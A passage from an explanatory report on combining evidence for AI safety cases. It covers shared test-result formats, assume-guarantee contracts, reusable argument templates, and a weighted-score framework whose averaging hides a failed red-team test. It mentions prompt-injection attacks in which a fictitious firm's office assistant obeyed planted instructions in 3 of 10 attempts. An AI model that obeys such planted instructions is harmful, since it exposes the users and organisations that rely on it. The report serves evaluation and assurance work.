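The shop also cannot calculate the model's hash, because it does not have the model. It only sends messages to the supplier's computers and receives replies. The supplier would have to state with each reply which version had produced it. A signature would make the supplier answerable for that statement, but the shop would still have to trust that the statement was true.

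Records of a model's origin could help with changes further back. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, describe the AI bill of materials, which extends software companies' component lists to cover AI components that change through retraining and use. They regard it as one of several partial solutions that nobody has yet connected into a full path from a rule, through tests, to an auditor's decision.

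### Sharing results item by item

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for test results and a public repository for them. Each record lists who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how they calculated the score. The format covers results from leaderboards, research papers and testing software. Its developers gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less formal comments from about 110, including people who build benchmarks and people who work on governance.

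The format makes results easier to compare but has no rule for combining them. It can also store the model's output on each test item, which could help the shop more than a rule would. Suppose the supplier and the filter's vendor ran the same 1,000 attacks, and the model failed on 30 and the filter missed 50. The totals do not show how many attacks got past both, but with results for each attack, the shop could count them. If there were 12, the joint failure rate for that set of attacks would be 1.2%.

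Both companies would have to agree on the attacks and share the results. They would not have to publish the attacks, since a list of numbered items marked "failed" or "blocked" would be enough. *Every Eval Ever* includes results for individual items only where they are available, and if a supplier publishes only its average, the shop cannot count the overlap.

### Contracts between components

Safety engineers can also combine evidence about components in a modular safety case, where each component has its own argument and the other arguments can rely on its conclusion under stated conditions. An assume-guarantee contract pairs those conditions, the assumption A, with a guarantee G that the component must meet whenever A holds.

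The shop's refund tool could have this contract:

- Assumption: the tool receives no more than one refund request per order.
- Guarantee: the tool pays no more than €200 per order.

The engineers' 300 scripted requests support the guarantee. But to use the contract, the shop has to show that something else in the system makes the assumption true, and nothing does. The engineers would probably have noticed this before release, rather than after nine orders had received more than one refund.

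*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts like this with probabilities. In one example, a car must brake automatically when it gets too close to the vehicle in front. One contract covers how accurately the car estimates the distance, another whether it then orders full braking, and a third how quickly it slows down. The evidence for each can be a formal proof, a series of simulated tests, or an assumption the engineer states openly.

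If the evidence shows that two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The first contract fails with probability at most 1 − p₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − p₂, so the probability that either fails cannot exceed the sum of the two. For the values in Zhao's ensemble, 0.8 and 0.6, that sum is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so both models are right with probability at least 0.4, which is the true worst case. This rule does not require the components to fail independently.

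However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the system grows. If ten components each work 99% of the time, the whole system is guaranteed to work at least 90% of the time, but if each works only 90% of the time, there is no guarantee for the whole.

Vin and colleagues recover some of this strength by dividing up the conditions in which the car drives. The car has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the laser's if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the middle one must be too, whatever the camera's reading.

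A proof therefore covers those conditions, so the engineers can run all their simulated tests on the others. To use invented figures, if the proof applied to 70% of situations and tests showed at least 95% reliability in the remaining 30%, overall reliability would be at least 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 98.5%. Vin and colleagues report that, for both the car and a drone, their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

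Both examples are simplified, and their results apply to the simulated systems rather than real vehicles. The tool also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so a simulator error that affected several tests would undermine the stated confidence.

Contracts could also reduce the work after a change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that a developer who replaces a model should need to renew only the contracts and evidence that depend on it. Zhao's graph has the same purpose, but a contract also states what the new model must guarantee. If the new model meets the old guarantee under the same assumption, the arguments for the other components can stay unchanged.

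It is harder to write a useful contract for a language model. Nobody can define a harmful answer as exactly as engineers can define "too close" in metres, and people attacking the shop's assistant will look for messages that break the contract's assumptions. The shop would do better to put strict guarantees on ordinary software, such as the per-order limit it added to the refund tool, so that the safety of its payments depends less on the model.

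In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe software that rewrites an autonomous system's safety argument whenever a formal specification or the result of checking it changes. They have built it for the design stage, though their framework also covers operation and later changes.

Even formal records require judgement. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering work, marks a record as ready once it has adequate evidence, but people have to decide what is adequate. Each record also applies only to its own unit of work, and the framework doesn't use the records to establish whether the whole system is safe.

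### Reusable safety arguments

Records and contracts supply the parts of a safety case, while templates help people to write the argument. Lee and colleagues published a set in January 2026. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and includes four patterns for common problems:

- a developer keeps discovering new abilities and faults through testing;
- no correct answers exist against which to measure the system;
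- the system changes after release;
- the system has to meet several numerical limits that may conflict.

For the third problem, the template's claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Anyone using the template has to show that the update followed a formal procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that live indicators are within limits set in advance. The shop could have used this as a checklist when its supplier replaced the model.

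Lee and colleagues tried the second pattern on a pilot system for a government evaluating tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid separately. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, so the researchers compared how consistent the pairs of reviewers were on 200 synthetic cases. Inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person paired with the model, both below the 5% limit.

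They conclude that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, but the figures support a narrower claim. If 3.0% and 2.8% are shares of the 200 cases, they differ by less than half a case. Agreement is also a poor measure of fairness, since a person and a model could both favour bids with polished English. In the argument, the human process counts as an acceptable standard because the government had already approved it. Lee and colleagues designed the pattern to compare a new system with an accepted one, not to demonstrate absolute safety, so any weaknesses of the human process could remain in the new process.

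*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for finding the parts of an argument that its author has forgotten. The team includes an engineer from Wayve, a self-driving technology company. The template divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and each stage has headings for people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings. Engineers fill in spreadsheets, which software can turn into diagrams. This makes omissions easier to see, but the evidence can still be weak even when every heading is filled in.

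### An average that hides a failure

Lupo, Vo and Locke's Trustworthy AI Posture framework, published in early 2026, combines different kinds of results by converting each into a success rate. A company starts with a claim, divides it into objectives and risks, and attaches tests to each risk. Every test yields only successes and failures. The company gives each part a weight and a minimum score, and software calculates weighted averages from the tests up to the original claim.

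The example is a fictitious firm with 2,000 employees that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The firm claims that the assistant protects data and resists attacks.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of data (four tests) | 60% | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Resistance to attacks and misuse (three tests) | 40% | 77% | 80% | Fail |
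| Whole claim | | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

The second part failed mainly because 3 of 10 red-teaming attempts to plant instructions for the assistant succeeded. The claim as a whole still passed, because the weighted average of the two parts was 81.8% (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 77%).

This claim should not be scored with an average, because it requires the assistant both to protect data and to resist attacks. Red-teaming makes up half of the score for resisting attacks and a fifth of the total. If every other test had a perfect score, all ten attacks could succeed and the total would still be 80%, which meets the minimum. Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise estimate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

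Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide failures, so they keep the failed part visible as an exception that the firm has to fix. This is much better than reporting 81.8% alone, and it gives managers a quick view of many systems. But a manager who looks only for green would approve an assistant that obeyed an attacker in three attempts out of ten. The shop could avoid this by setting a minimum that no other score can offset, just as it would not accept unlimited refunds in exchange for more accurate answers about deliveries.

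The framework also does not check whether the tests were sound or whether anyone tampered with the results. Lupo and colleagues rated it above 13 existing frameworks for auditing AI on a scale they designed themselves, and they acknowledge the risk of bias in this comparison.

### Trials on real systems

The table shows what each approach could do for the shop and how its developers have tried it out.

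| Approach | Problem it addresses | Trial or example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's records and rules | Finding and recalculating results after a change | A hypothetical chatbot with illustrative values |
| Shared formats for results | Knowing what a score measures, and comparing scores | A public repository of test results |
| Contracts | Combining results for components without assuming independent failures | A simulated car and drone |
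| Reusable templates | Writing an argument with fewer omissions | A government pilot with synthetic bids |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | Summarising many unlike tests for managers | A fictitious firm that uses a real product |

None of these trials followed a deployed AI product through a series of changes and compared the automated conclusions with what happened. The government pilot comes closest to ordinary use, but it compared two ways of working at one point in time, so it did not test whether an argument stays valid after an update.

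Some of these parts are more developed in medicine and engineering. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, a pedestrian-detecting emergency-braking system for cars. Its developers linked a safety case to a monitor that recognises inputs unlike the training data, which checks one of the safety case's assumptions while the system is running. The review also covers work that connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can lead to new evidence and another safety evaluation.

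According to the same review, the American College of Radiology's ACR Assess-AI programme supports the monitoring of AI tools for medical images across multiple healthcare facilities. Such a programme can provide the live measurements that Zhao's framework needs, using data from real patients. But if a tool's accuracy falls at one hospital, someone still has to find out whether the cause is the tool, a new scanner or a different group of patients before deciding which claims about the tool no longer hold.
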